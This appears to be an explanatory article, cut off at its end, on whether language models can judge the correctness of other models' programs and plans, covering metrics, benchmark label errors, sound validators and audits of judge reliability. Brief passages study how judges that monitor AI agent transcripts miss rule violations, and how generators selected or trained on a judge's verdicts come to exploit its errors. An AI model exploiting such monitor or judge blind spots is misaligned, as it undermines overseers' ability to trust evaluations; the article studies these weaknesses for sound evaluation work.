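# Can large language models judge whether another model's output is correct?

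## What it means to judge correctness, and how judges are scored

A large language model that can write a computer program can also assess whether a program works. Researchers call a model that does this a judge, or sometimes a discriminator or verifier. The model that wrote the output being judged is the generator. The judge and generator may be different models or the same model with different prompts.

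The most direct way to check a program is to run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Often nobody has written such tests, or the few that exist leave most of the program's behaviour unchecked. Running code can also be slow. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) worked with queries in SQL, the standard database query language. A single query on one of their larger databases could take more than ten minutes, so they stopped each run after 60 seconds. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that judging code by reading it scales better, because a system that samples many solutions to each problem would otherwise have to manage an environment in which all of them can run. People can also judge code by reading it, but they are slow and expensive.

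*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that rank models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal in training, and pick the best of several samples when a model is used. In this last use, called re-ranking, the generator might produce five programs, and the user gets the one the judge scores highest. A judge's verdict can also determine when a model stops generating solutions. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then prompted separately to check it, and this repeated until a check came back positive. A mistaken verdict shifts a benchmark score slightly, but in training it rewards the generator for output the judge wrongly approved.

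### What counts as correct

A program is executable if it runs without an error. It is correct if it also does what the task asked, on every input the task allows. For example, a query that sorts by the wrong column is executable but returns the wrong answer. Some systems put an executability check before the judge. They run the program first and reject it if it fails, whatever score the judge would have given.

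In classical planning, the word "plan" has a much narrower meaning than a to-do list. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning problem as a domain, an initial state and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as "block A is on the table". The domain lists the available actions, each with preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen) and effects (facts it adds or deletes). In symbols, an action *a* is executable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and carrying it out turns *s* into (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A plan is a sequence of actions. It is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and it is correct, or valid, if the goal also holds at the end.

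The usual illustration is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can lift a block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that nothing sits on top of it. It can set a block down on another block only if that other block is clear. Suppose that there are three blocks. C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. A generator proposes this plan:

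| Step | Action | Preconditions | Do they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is on A, C is clear, the hand is empty | Yes |
| 2 | Stack C on B | The hand holds C, B is clear | Yes |
| 3 | Pick up A | A is on the table, A is clear, the hand is empty | Yes |
| 4 | Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | No: C is on B |

Step 4 is impossible, so the plan is not executable, even though its last line matches the goal. A judge can find the fault by tracking where C went in step 2, without any skill at planning. If step 2 had put C on the table, all four actions would be executable and the plan would be valid. If step 4 had instead stacked A on C, every action would be executable, but the plan would still be wrong because A would end up on C instead of B. Some of the prompts that Stechly and colleagues used required the judge to distinguish these two failures. For an inexecutable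 plan, the judge had to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, and for a plan that ran but missed the goal, it had to list the unmet goal conditions.

### Ways to get a verdict

The method that needs the least computation takes a score from the model's probabilities before the model has written anything. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Chen and colleagues showed the judge a problem and a program, asked whether the program was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the program's score. With open models they could compute this directly. OpenAI's interface exposed only the five most likely tokens, so there they used the probability of "Yes" if it appeared, one minus the probability of "No" if only "No" appeared, and zero if neither did. The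 score is continuous, which makes it convenient for ranking candidates, but the judge can't write out any reasoning before it answers. To judge the plan above, it would have to follow C through four steps before producing a single token.

Alternatively, the judge can write an argument that ends with a verdict. Stechly and colleagues tried several versions of this on plans. They asked GPT-4 to declare the plan valid or invalid and explain any failure, to give the verdict in a fixed format, or to think step by step before filling in that format. Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, so they do this without being asked. The verdict is usually just yes or no, so two programs that both pass are tied.

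A numerical score restores some of the ordering. Jiang and colleagues use the term "pointwise" for judges that grade one output at a time, typically from one to five. Some write a rationale first. Others have an extra layer on top of the language model, trained to produce a single number and no text. Scoring by the probability of "Yes" is also pointwise.

In pairwise judging, by contrast, the judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Jiang and colleagues had general-purpose models write their own solution first and then compare the two candidates with it, with no ties allowed. They found pairwise comparison more accurate than scalar pointwise scoring on coding tasks. However, the two formats measure different things. In these benchmarks exactly one output in each pair is correct, so a pairwise judge only has to find the one that seems more likely to be wrong. Outside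 a benchmark both outputs may be wrong, and the judge will still pick one.

Since the order of the two outputs can change a verdict, careful studies show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. Jiang and colleagues average the two trials. Tan and colleagues give credit only when the judge prefers the correct output in both orders, or prefers it in one and calls a tie in the other. Percentages from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. A judge that always picks the first output scores 50% under the averaging rule and 0% under the stricter one, while a judge that flips a coin each time scores 50% and 25%.

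### Where the ground truth comes from

To score a judge, a researcher needs a label for each output from some source other than the judge. This label is the ground truth, and for programs it mostly comes from unit tests, which pair an input with the expected result. In *CodeJudge-Eval*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran model-written solutions to programming-contest problems and recorded, for every test, whether the code failed to compile, crashed, exceeded two seconds, gave a wrong answer or passed. They labelled code "correct" only if it passed every test. Because a faulty program can pass a small set of tests by luck, they kept only problems with more than 20 tests at the introductory level, 80 at the interview level and 40 at the competition level. This left 457 of the 5,000 problems.

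Tests can also fail code that works. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real repair tasks from open-source Python projects, which OpenAI built in 2024 by having experts remove faulty tasks from an earlier collection. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently. Engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a working repair that names its function something else fails. In another, the original code change fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Because the audited tasks were not a random sample, the 59.4% rate can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, but even if every unaudited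 task were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it was little better. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the prompt left open, while others barely exercise the requested feature and let incomplete repairs pass. Reviewers disagreed about how often tests are too lenient. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in a review led by AI agents.

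The standard way to check a generator's database query is to run it and a human-written reference query, then compare the two result tables. An incorrect query can return the right table by coincidence, particularly on a small database. Errors in the reference queries are a larger problem. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in two popular benchmarks for turning English questions into SQL, affecting 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of the 121 examples with public answers in Spider 2.0-Snow. One BIRD question asks which state special schools enrol the most pupils in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query reads a column that includes kindergarten. A generator that correctly excludes kindergarten pupils can therefore be marked wrong, and a judge that correctly accepts its query loses a point.

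Those two percentages call for some caution because they count ambiguous questions as well as wrong queries, and because an AI agent proposed most of the suspect examples before experts ruled on them. Still, when Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD examples and re-ran 16 systems, one system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first.

Plans have the best ground truth of the three. A problem can have many valid plans, so comparing answers with one reference plan would reject some correct answers. *ProtoReasoning* and similar work use a plan validator instead.

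*ProtoReasoning* (2025) counts any plan that passes the validator VAL as correct, without using a reference plan. VAL reads a formal description of the problem, applies the actions in order while checking each one's preconditions, and then compares the final state with the goal. A validator like this is a clear example of a sound checker, a program that accepts an output only if it meets a formal specification.

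VAL falls slightly short of that ideal. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it could confuse two facts if their object names formed the same string when joined. For example, it could mistake a fact about objects "OA" and "OB" for one about "O" and "AOB", which let them construct incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also sometimes rejected valid plans containing an action with no preconditions, and it crashed on 111 instances from planning competitions. They wrote a replacement and proved by computer that it matches their formal definition of a valid plan. The wrong verdicts did not occur on the competition problems, so they probably matter little for Blocksworld results.

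Such a proof still depends on how a correct plan is defined. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, point out that ambiguities in the standard planning language lead to different readings of what a correct plan is. The problem description may also be wrong. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, a 2013 paper on emergency response, gives the example of a specification with the wrong number of responders, which would lead a validator to approve a plan for a team of the wrong size.

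Experts supply the label when no program can. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdsourced workers under time pressure judge difficult code and proofs poorly because they tend to favour the answer that sounds more plausible or is longer. JudgeBench therefore takes its labels from automatic checkers. These checkers marked some right answers wrong over trivial formatting, so the team had a second language model re-grade the answers and discarded every case where the model and the checker disagreed.

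### Scoring the judge

The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of its verdicts that match the ground-truth labels. Accuracy can be very misleading. If 90 of 100 programs are correct, a judge that accepts all 100 scores 90%. A judge that accepts 88 of the correct programs and 7 of the 10 wrong ones gives 88 + 3 = 91 correct verdicts, so its accuracy is 91%, but it catches only 3 of the 10 errors.

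Accuracy combines a judge's performance on correct outputs with its performance on wrong ones, and two rates measure these separately. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts, here 88/90, or about 98%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, here 7/10, or 70%. (Some papers instead give the true negative rate, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Unlike accuracy, neither rate depends on how many of the programs are correct. If half the programs were wrong and both rates stayed the same, the judge's accuracy would drop to about 64%. Anyone who knows both rates can also correct a measured pass rate for the judge's mistakes.

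Researchers who want a single number often use macro F1 or Cohen's kappa. Each class, "correct" and "wrong", has its own F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of outputs the judge put in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of outputs belonging to the class that the judge put there). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In the example, F1 is 0.95 for "correct" and 0.40 for "wrong", so macro F1 is 0.68.

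Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.91. The expected agreement p_e is what two independent raters would reach if their acceptance rates matched those of the judge and the ground truth. The judge accepts 95 programs and 90 are correct, so p_e is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. Kappa is then 0.05/0.14, or about 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

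| Measure | The judge in the example | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| True positive rate | 98% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 70% | 100% |
| Macro F1 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0 |

Accuracy can be misleading in published results too. In the easiest version of CodeJudge-Eval, the judge labels code as correct, failing to compile, or having some other error. Zhao and colleagues found that always choosing the most common label gives 81.18% accuracy. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, reached 84.30%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 80.11%. But Claude was clearly the best of the three on macro F1, scoring 50.83 out of 100, compared with 38.16 for GPT-4o and 29.87 for always choosing the most common label.

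All of these measures need a yes-or-no verdict or a label. For judges that produce scores, Chen and colleagues use discrimination accuracy, which is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong program in which the correct one gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. This measure uses no threshold, so a judge that gives every correct program 0.95 and every wrong one 0.90 scores 100%, even though it would pass every program at a cut-off of 0.5. Something similar seems to have happened in their data. On queries from BIRD, four versions of the open model CodeLlama had discrimination accuracies from 44.6% to 62.1%, but an identical macro F1 of 46.7 out of 100. The most likely explanation is that all four gave every query the same verdict, which would produce that F1 if about 88% of the queries shared one label.

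Re-ranking is also measured by Hit@1, the share of batches in which the judge's top-scoring candidate is correct. Of these measures, Hit@1 is the closest to what a user experiences. It depends heavily on the generator, because no judge can find a correct program in a batch that has none. On BIRD, GPT-4-Turbo had a discrimination accuracy of 76.2% but a Hit@1 of 20.3%. The ceiling was only 27.0%, which Chen and colleagues found by having a simulated judge with access to the right answers re-rank the generator's samples.

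## Three views on whether a model's verdict can be trusted

A judge's score on a labelled set shows how often it was right on that set. How far to trust it elsewhere depends partly on what a language model does when it checks an answer, which researchers disagree about. Some expect checking answers to be easier for models than producing them, so a model could usefully review work it could not have done itself. Others would use language models only to propose answers and leave every final decision to a sound checker. A third group, mostly people who work on evaluation, treats a judge like any other measuring instrument and asks for its error rates before using it.

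### Checking is easier than producing

Suppose someone wants to colour the 20 points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, ways to assign the colours, and with every known method the work of finding a valid colouring can grow far faster than the graph. Checking a colouring takes one pass over the lines, and there are at most 54 lines if no two cross, as in the graphs that Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4.

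Graph colouring belongs to NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some NP problems can't be solved as quickly. Checking a plan is similarly easier than finding one, because a validator goes through the actions once, whereas a planner has to choose among sequences whose number multiplies with every extra step.

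Applying this to language models requires two further assumptions. One is that a model makes fewer mistakes on a task that needs less computation. The other is that a model can use its skill at checking on its own output, even though whatever caused an error may also affect the check. If both hold, a model that solves 40% of problems at the first attempt could sample several answers, keep one it judges correct, and score well above 40% without outside help.

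The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) named the idea in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* and gave a wider set of examples. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any user can quickly see whether the site works. Wei also gives examples where checking is no faster. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

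Preparation can widen the gap between how hard a task is to solve and how hard a solution is to check. An answer key makes it trivial to check an answer to a competition problem, and a good set of tests makes it trivial to check a program. Wei concludes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and calls this the "verifier's law". In the ideal task, everyone agrees on how good a solution is, and a computer can check many solutions at once in seconds. The check should also track quality closely and make it possible to rank solutions. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking, for instance to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons.

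Most of Wei's convincing cases involve an answer key, a test suite or plain arithmetic rather than a language model's opinion. Wei is closer to pessimistic about checking code by reading it, calling this tedious and listing some data-processing programs among the tasks where following someone else's solution takes as long as writing one. Wei therefore gives good reasons to expect progress on tasks with automatic checks, but much weaker reasons to trust a judge that reads a program without running it.

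In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a more modest conclusion from the same asymmetry, that checking deserves study as a skill separate from solving. In one of their examples, from convex optimisation, a solver can provide a second set of numbers, called a dual certificate, that lets anyone quickly confirm that no better solution exists.

Programs rarely come with a short proof that they are correct. A colouring can be verified by checking a short list of lines, but no short list covers every input a program may receive. There is often a short proof that a program fails, which is a single input that produces the wrong result. A judge that names such an input is easy to believe because anyone can try it. When a judge reports that it found no fault, there is usually nothing comparable to try.

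In 2023 several groups built systems on the expectation that models could review their own output. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a single model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it in response, with no extra training. In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent attempts a task, writes a short account of what went wrong, and keeps that account in memory for the next attempt.

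The Reflexion and Self-Refine papers made large claims, some of which Stechly and colleagues collect. Reflexion described an "emergent property of self-reflection in LLMs" and compared the feedback a model writes for itself to a gradient, the signal that determines how a network's weights change in training. Self-Refine claimed that a model whose first answer falls short "can often provide useful feedback" and improve the answer.

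### Only a sound checker should decide

The main opposition came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) stated their objection in one sentence of *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, and the group developed it in later papers. The number of steps in an algorithm matters for a system that carries out the algorithm, but they argue that language models do something closer to approximate retrieval, reconstructing text that resembles their training data. On this view, how easy a task is for a language model depends on how much similar material was in its training data, not on the task's theoretical complexity, so the argument from NP does not extend from computers in general to language models.

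In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) see no reason to expect a model's criticisms to be even roughly relevant unless its training included "corrections data" as well as correct data. They also conclude that a model can't improve itself by generating plans, filtering them with its own verdicts and training on the ones it accepts.

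They support the retrieval account with an experiment on producing plans. When they renamed the actions and objects in Blocksworld but kept the structure of the problems, the leading models of early 2024 did far worse. Given only a description of the problem, Claude 3 Opus went from 356 correct plans out of 600 to none, and GPT-4 went from 210 to 1. A conventional planner would have done equally well on both versions. This is strong evidence that the models relied on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that they did nothing else, since people would also find the renamed puzzle harder.

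They also argue that a model spends a fixed amount of computation on each token, so it answers "yes" or "no" equally fast whether the question is trivial or, in the general case, undecidable. This fairly describes a judge that replies at once. But reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they reply, and more for a harder question, so computation is fixed for each token but not for the whole verdict.

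The group tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) and still recommended attaching an external verifier. By then, the main reason was that a sound verifier guarantees that any answer it accepts is correct. In one domain, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in a 50-round loop with such a verifier, for $2.48, and every answer it returned had passed the verifier's check.

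Kambhampati and colleagues could mean that language models judge plans badly, which better models could disprove. They could also mean that a language model's approval guarantees nothing, which would remain true however accurate models became, because even a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can't prove that any particular plan is correct. They come close to making this distinction themselves in a footnote, where they allow that one could train a language model to verify plans if soundness is not required.

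In their proposal, LLM-Modulo, a language model reads the problem and suggests a plan, which a set of critics then examines. "Hard" critics are separate programs that test whether the plan is correct. A hard critic could be the validator VAL for a formal planning problem, or a simulator or a set of unit tests for other problems. "Soft" critics comment on things like style or the user's preferences, and these can be language models. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the model suggests another plan. The loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

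With a poor generator, this loop may be slow or find no answer, but it cannot return a plan that the hard critics reject. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds of feedback, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems and 70% of problems in a logistics domain. It solved only about 10% of the renamed Blocksworld problems because it rarely proposed a plausible plan.

Where VAL can check a plan, a conventional planner can usually find one, often with orders of magnitude less computation. Kambhampati and colleagues concede this, but they intend their loop for problems that no planner's input language can fully express, such as planning a holiday with a budget and some loosely worded wishes. On a travel-planning benchmark where the best prompting methods had given GPT-3.5-Turbo a 0.7% success rate, their loop did about six times as well as the baselines, which still left most trips unplanned.

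They also dispute the evidence for self-critique. Some of the studies used tasks such as essay writing, where nobody could say for certain whether the criticism had helped. In others, a simulator or the computer's operating system did the real checking. For example, Reflexion was tested in AlfWorld, a simulated household where the simulator responds to what the agent does.

#### Can a model produce what it does not understand?

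West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, gave a different reason to doubt that judging comes easily to a good generator. A person who can write an expert summary can nearly always recognise one. Generative models learn by reproducing expert output directly, so they might acquire the ability to write the summary without the understanding that a human author would need. For a task *t*, let *g* measure how well someone generates answers and *u* how well they understand them. The hypothesis is then:

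g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

In words, if a person and a model generate equally well, the person will understand better, by a margin ε large enough to matter. West and colleagues measured understanding in two ways. In "selective" tests, the model had to pick the right answer from several candidates, which is close to what a pairwise judge does. In "interrogative" tests, it answered questions about text it had just written.

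The selective tests covered 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summarisation and common-sense questions. On ten of them, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was better than human workers at generating answers but worse at selecting them. Both models showed this pattern on seven. When choosing a summary, GPT-4 was right every time if the wrong options were off topic, but 19% of the time if their errors were subtle. People did well in both cases.

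However, the hypothesis compares models with humans, so it could be true of a model that judges better than it generates. This is roughly what happened in the image experiments, where the models that selected images were less accurate than people but more accurate than the image generator. The selectors and the generator were separate systems, which limits the comparison. None of the 13 datasets contained programs or plans, and both language models are now outdated.

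#### A proof that nobody had to believe

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model Claude. This is a demanding case of using a language model to produce an answer and a sound checker to verify it. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a comparatively small program, the kernel, checks every step. It was too long to referee in the usual way. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

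Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any proof in Lean: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement and not another, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), had answered all four in the proof's favour. They took the statement from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had already vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

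Other mathematicians repeated the work. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a second, independently written kernel checked the 1,484,729 declarations on which the main theorems depend and found no errors. Both Rubinstein and Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A Claude system therefore helped both to find the proof and to test it. This does not undermine the result, because the agent only ran the checkers and its opinion of the proof was not used as evidence.

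Torres also reports that, in the same days, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which had no Lean code to check. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. A model can therefore be a useful critic where no sound checker is available, particularly when it points to a specific step that a person can examine. If the models had found no problems, few mathematicians would have taken that as proof that the draft was correct.

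#### Who wrote the specification?

Buzzard's first and third questions point to a weakness in relying on sound checkers: the specification may be wrong, as with the miscounted emergency responders. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that language models make this problem worse. In ordinary program verification, a person writes the specification independently of the program being checked. When a language model produces both the answer and the formal statement to check, the checker may certify a valid proof of the wrong statement. One system in Yin's survey uses Lean to check a model's reasoning step by step, but a language model writes the statements that Lean proves, so a mistranslated step can pass the check.

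Yin also separates correctness from completeness. Substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not show that −2 is also one. This distinction is a point of logic and does not depend on Yin's empirical evidence. The survey behind Yin's argument is thin, with 17 papers, 11 of them assessed from their abstracts, and in Yin's own case studies on mathematics and code, the added verification did not improve accuracy.

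Few programming tasks have a specification like that of the Riemann hypothesis, which was short, old and agreed on by experts in advance. Kambhampati and colleagues promise that an LLM-Modulo plan is "guaranteed correct by its model", where the model is the formal description of the domain. They expect language models to help write that description, with people correcting the result, and in the travel study a language model helped list and program the critics. They also count unit tests among the hard critics, but a faulty program can pass its tests, so such a critic isn't strictly sound.

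### A judge is an instrument with measurable errors

A bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is still useful to anyone who knows about the two kilos. The case for treating judges as instruments is much the same. Nobody needs to settle whether a model reasons or retrieves in order to count how often it accepts wrong programs. The correction of a measured pass rate, mentioned earlier, then takes only simple algebra. If a share π of outputs is correct, the judge will accept a share

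a = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π), and therefore π = (a − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the judge in the earlier example, which accepted 95 of 100 programs, the formula gives (0.95 − 0.70) / (0.98 − 0.70), or about 90% correct, which is the right answer, from a judge that misses most errors.

This correction works only if the rates still hold where the judge is used. Suppose the same judge moves to a new generator that is right half the time and makes subtler mistakes, so the false positive rate rises from 70% to 80%. The judge now accepts about 89% of outputs. Applying the old rates would give an estimate that 68% of outputs are correct, when only 50% are. Zhou and colleagues observed this kind of shift, finding that judges catch fewer of the errors made by stronger generators. The correction also fixes only the average. It can't identify which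 accepted programs are wrong, so it doesn't help a user decide whether to run a particular one.

Some researchers therefore want each judge tested before use, on material like the material it will judge. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built a tool for this, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). They argue that a single figure for agreement with human raters on a small sample is little help in predicting how a judge will react to ordinary variation in its input. Their tool alters the answers in an existing dataset. Some alterations should change the verdict, such as rewriting an answer so that it breaks the rule the judge is enforcing, while others should have no effect, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing, or lengthening the answer without changing its content. The tool also submits identical answers repeatedly to check whether the verdict changes.

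None of the four judges tested was reliable on all four benchmarks. In one benchmark, the judges had to detect harmful conduct in transcripts of AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 94% of the transcripts edited to comply with the rules but only 69% of those edited to break them. Gemini 2.5 Pro erred more often in the other direction, flagging a quarter of the compliant transcripts. On a misuse benchmark, the judges on average changed their verdict in only half of the cases where they should have. Llama 4 Maverick, the cheapest of the four, did at least as well overall as the expensive models.

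The samples are too small to rank the judges. There were 16 transcripts of each kind, so Claude's 69% means 11 out of 16, and the 88% scored by three other judges means 14. Most of the remaining tests used about ten items, and a judge that gets seven out of ten right could have a true accuracy from roughly 35% to 93%. None of the benchmarks involved judging whether programs or plans were correct. The study is more useful as a demonstration of the method and its difficulties. The model that edited the transcripts often refused to insert violations, and people had to revise 14 of the 16 by hand.

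#### The audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran a much larger test in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models from nine providers, in 118 runs on three benchmarks. MT-Bench tests whether a model can pick which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred, and allows ties. JudgeBench tests whether it can pick which of two answers is objectively correct. RewardBench consists of pairs in which one answer is already marked as better.

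Their headline finding is that plain agreement flatters a judge. On MT-Bench, every model's rate of exact agreement with the human label exceeded its Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, by between about 34 and 41 points. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Some of the results:

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
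|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 0.51 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 0.49 | 96% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 0.46 | 81% | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 0.47 | 66% | 0.28 |

Norman and colleagues attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance, but chance can't account for all of it. If two raters would agree a third of the time by luck, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.77, and if they would agree half the time, to 0.70. Gemini's reported kappa is 0.51. Ties probably explain much of the difference. The agreement rate leaves out every comparison that the human experts called a tie, while kappa appears to include them, so picking a winner in those cases lowers only a judge's kappa. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the gap of 34 to 41 points combines the effects of chance and ties, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from another judge's score.

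Someone who chose a judge by its agreement with human preferences could easily end up with one that is poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Of 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench, which measures that agreement, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify correct answers. The judges' scores also vary more on JudgeBench, from 0.27 to 0.88, than on MT-Bench, where they all fall between 0.38 and 0.51.

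The audit also shows that repeating a measurement does not reveal every bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same pairs, with a test-retest reliability of 0.99, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, swapping the two answers changed its verdict in 37% of cases. Earlier studies had found that a preference for longer answers was a serious problem, but the audit found almost none in any of the 21 models, at least with the one prompt it used.

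Based on these results, Norman and colleagues propose a minimum procedure to follow before deploying a judge. The steps are to report kappa alongside agreement, show each pair in both orders, repeat the run at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. If the judge is very consistent, they recommend checking its position bias before calling it reliable. To keep the comparison even, they switched off or sharply limited reasoning in the models that offer it, so the figures for GPT-5.4 and several others probably understate what those models can do with full reasoning.

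Two other papers propose more things to measure. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) checks whether several judges make the same mistakes, since a panel whose errors coincide is little better than one member. It also tracks what the surrounding software does when it can't read a verdict. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) is named after the faint signal that a light sensor gives off in total darkness. Its tests include cloned outputs, which leave a judge no real difference to find. In a study of 102 items, the judging set-up passed all of these tests but failed both of the stricter tests of whether its verdicts were useful. This suggests that a judge can behave properly when there is no difference to find and still fail to detect real ones.

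A judge's error rate, measured on an ordinary sample, can be badly out of date once outputs are selected or trained to win the judge's approval. Sampling a thousand programs and keeping the one the judge rates highest favours any wrong program that the judge overrates. Training a generator on the judge's verdicts has the same effect, more strongly. The only remedy is to keep collecting labels from tests, validators or experts.

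### The factual questions between them

Much of this disagreement is about facts that experiments can establish. The simplest is whether a model notices that a program will crash or that a step in a plan is impossible. The model is given everything it needs for that check, so if checking is easy for language models, it should be easy here.

Planning problems allow a sharper test of the retrieval argument. GPT-4 was poor at checking plans, as Kambhampati's group expected, but that result alone can't show whether the weakness was specific to one generation of models or inherent in language models. Results from GPT-5 and other later models help answer this, especially on problems with unfamiliar names, as do the effects of model size, long reasoning, and training on examples of errors. If reasoning alone turns a bad checker into a good one, a shortage of "corrections data" was not the only problem.

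To find out whether judging is easier than solving, researchers also need to test the same model at both on the same problems. Comparing models with people, as West and colleagues did, can't answer this question.

People who want to use judges as instruments need to know, above all, how stable the errors are. A judge that always passes too many wrong programs is easy to correct for, but one that is lenient with some generators and harsh with others, or that changes its verdict when the layout changes, has to be measured again each time. The acceptable size of the error also depends on the use. A judge may be used to pick the best of five programs, decide when to stop searching or approve a plan for a robot, and an accuracy that helps with one of these tasks may do harm in another.

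## Whether models notice that a program does not run

A missing bracket is visible in a program's text, but nobody can tell from a query alone that it will fail because it asks for a column named `country` and the table calls that column `nationality`. A division by zero may depend on a value computed forty lines earlier. A computer reports each of these errors when it reaches the faulty code, and it needs no information about the program's purpose to do so.

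In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested whether language models notice when a program does not run. They used CodeLlama-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, to write five candidate programs for each problem in three collections. BIRD and Spider contain English questions to be answered with SQL queries. GSM8K contains school maths word problems, which the model answered with short Python programs. Several models, including CodeLlama-13B itself, then judged the programs. Each program's score was the probability that the judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the program was correct.

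Chen and colleagues paired correct and wrong programs for the same problem, which gave 409 pairs for Spider, 269 for BIRD and 1,238 for GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B did worst on BIRD, where it preferred the correct query in only 49.4% of pairs. They examined 50 of its mistakes on BIRD, and in 25 the query it preferred could not run.

That is half of the sampled mistakes of one model on its worst dataset, not half of all its verdicts, so it doesn't measure how often language models miss broken code. With only 50 pairs in the sample, the true share of that model's mistakes on the dataset could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

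### What running the programs added

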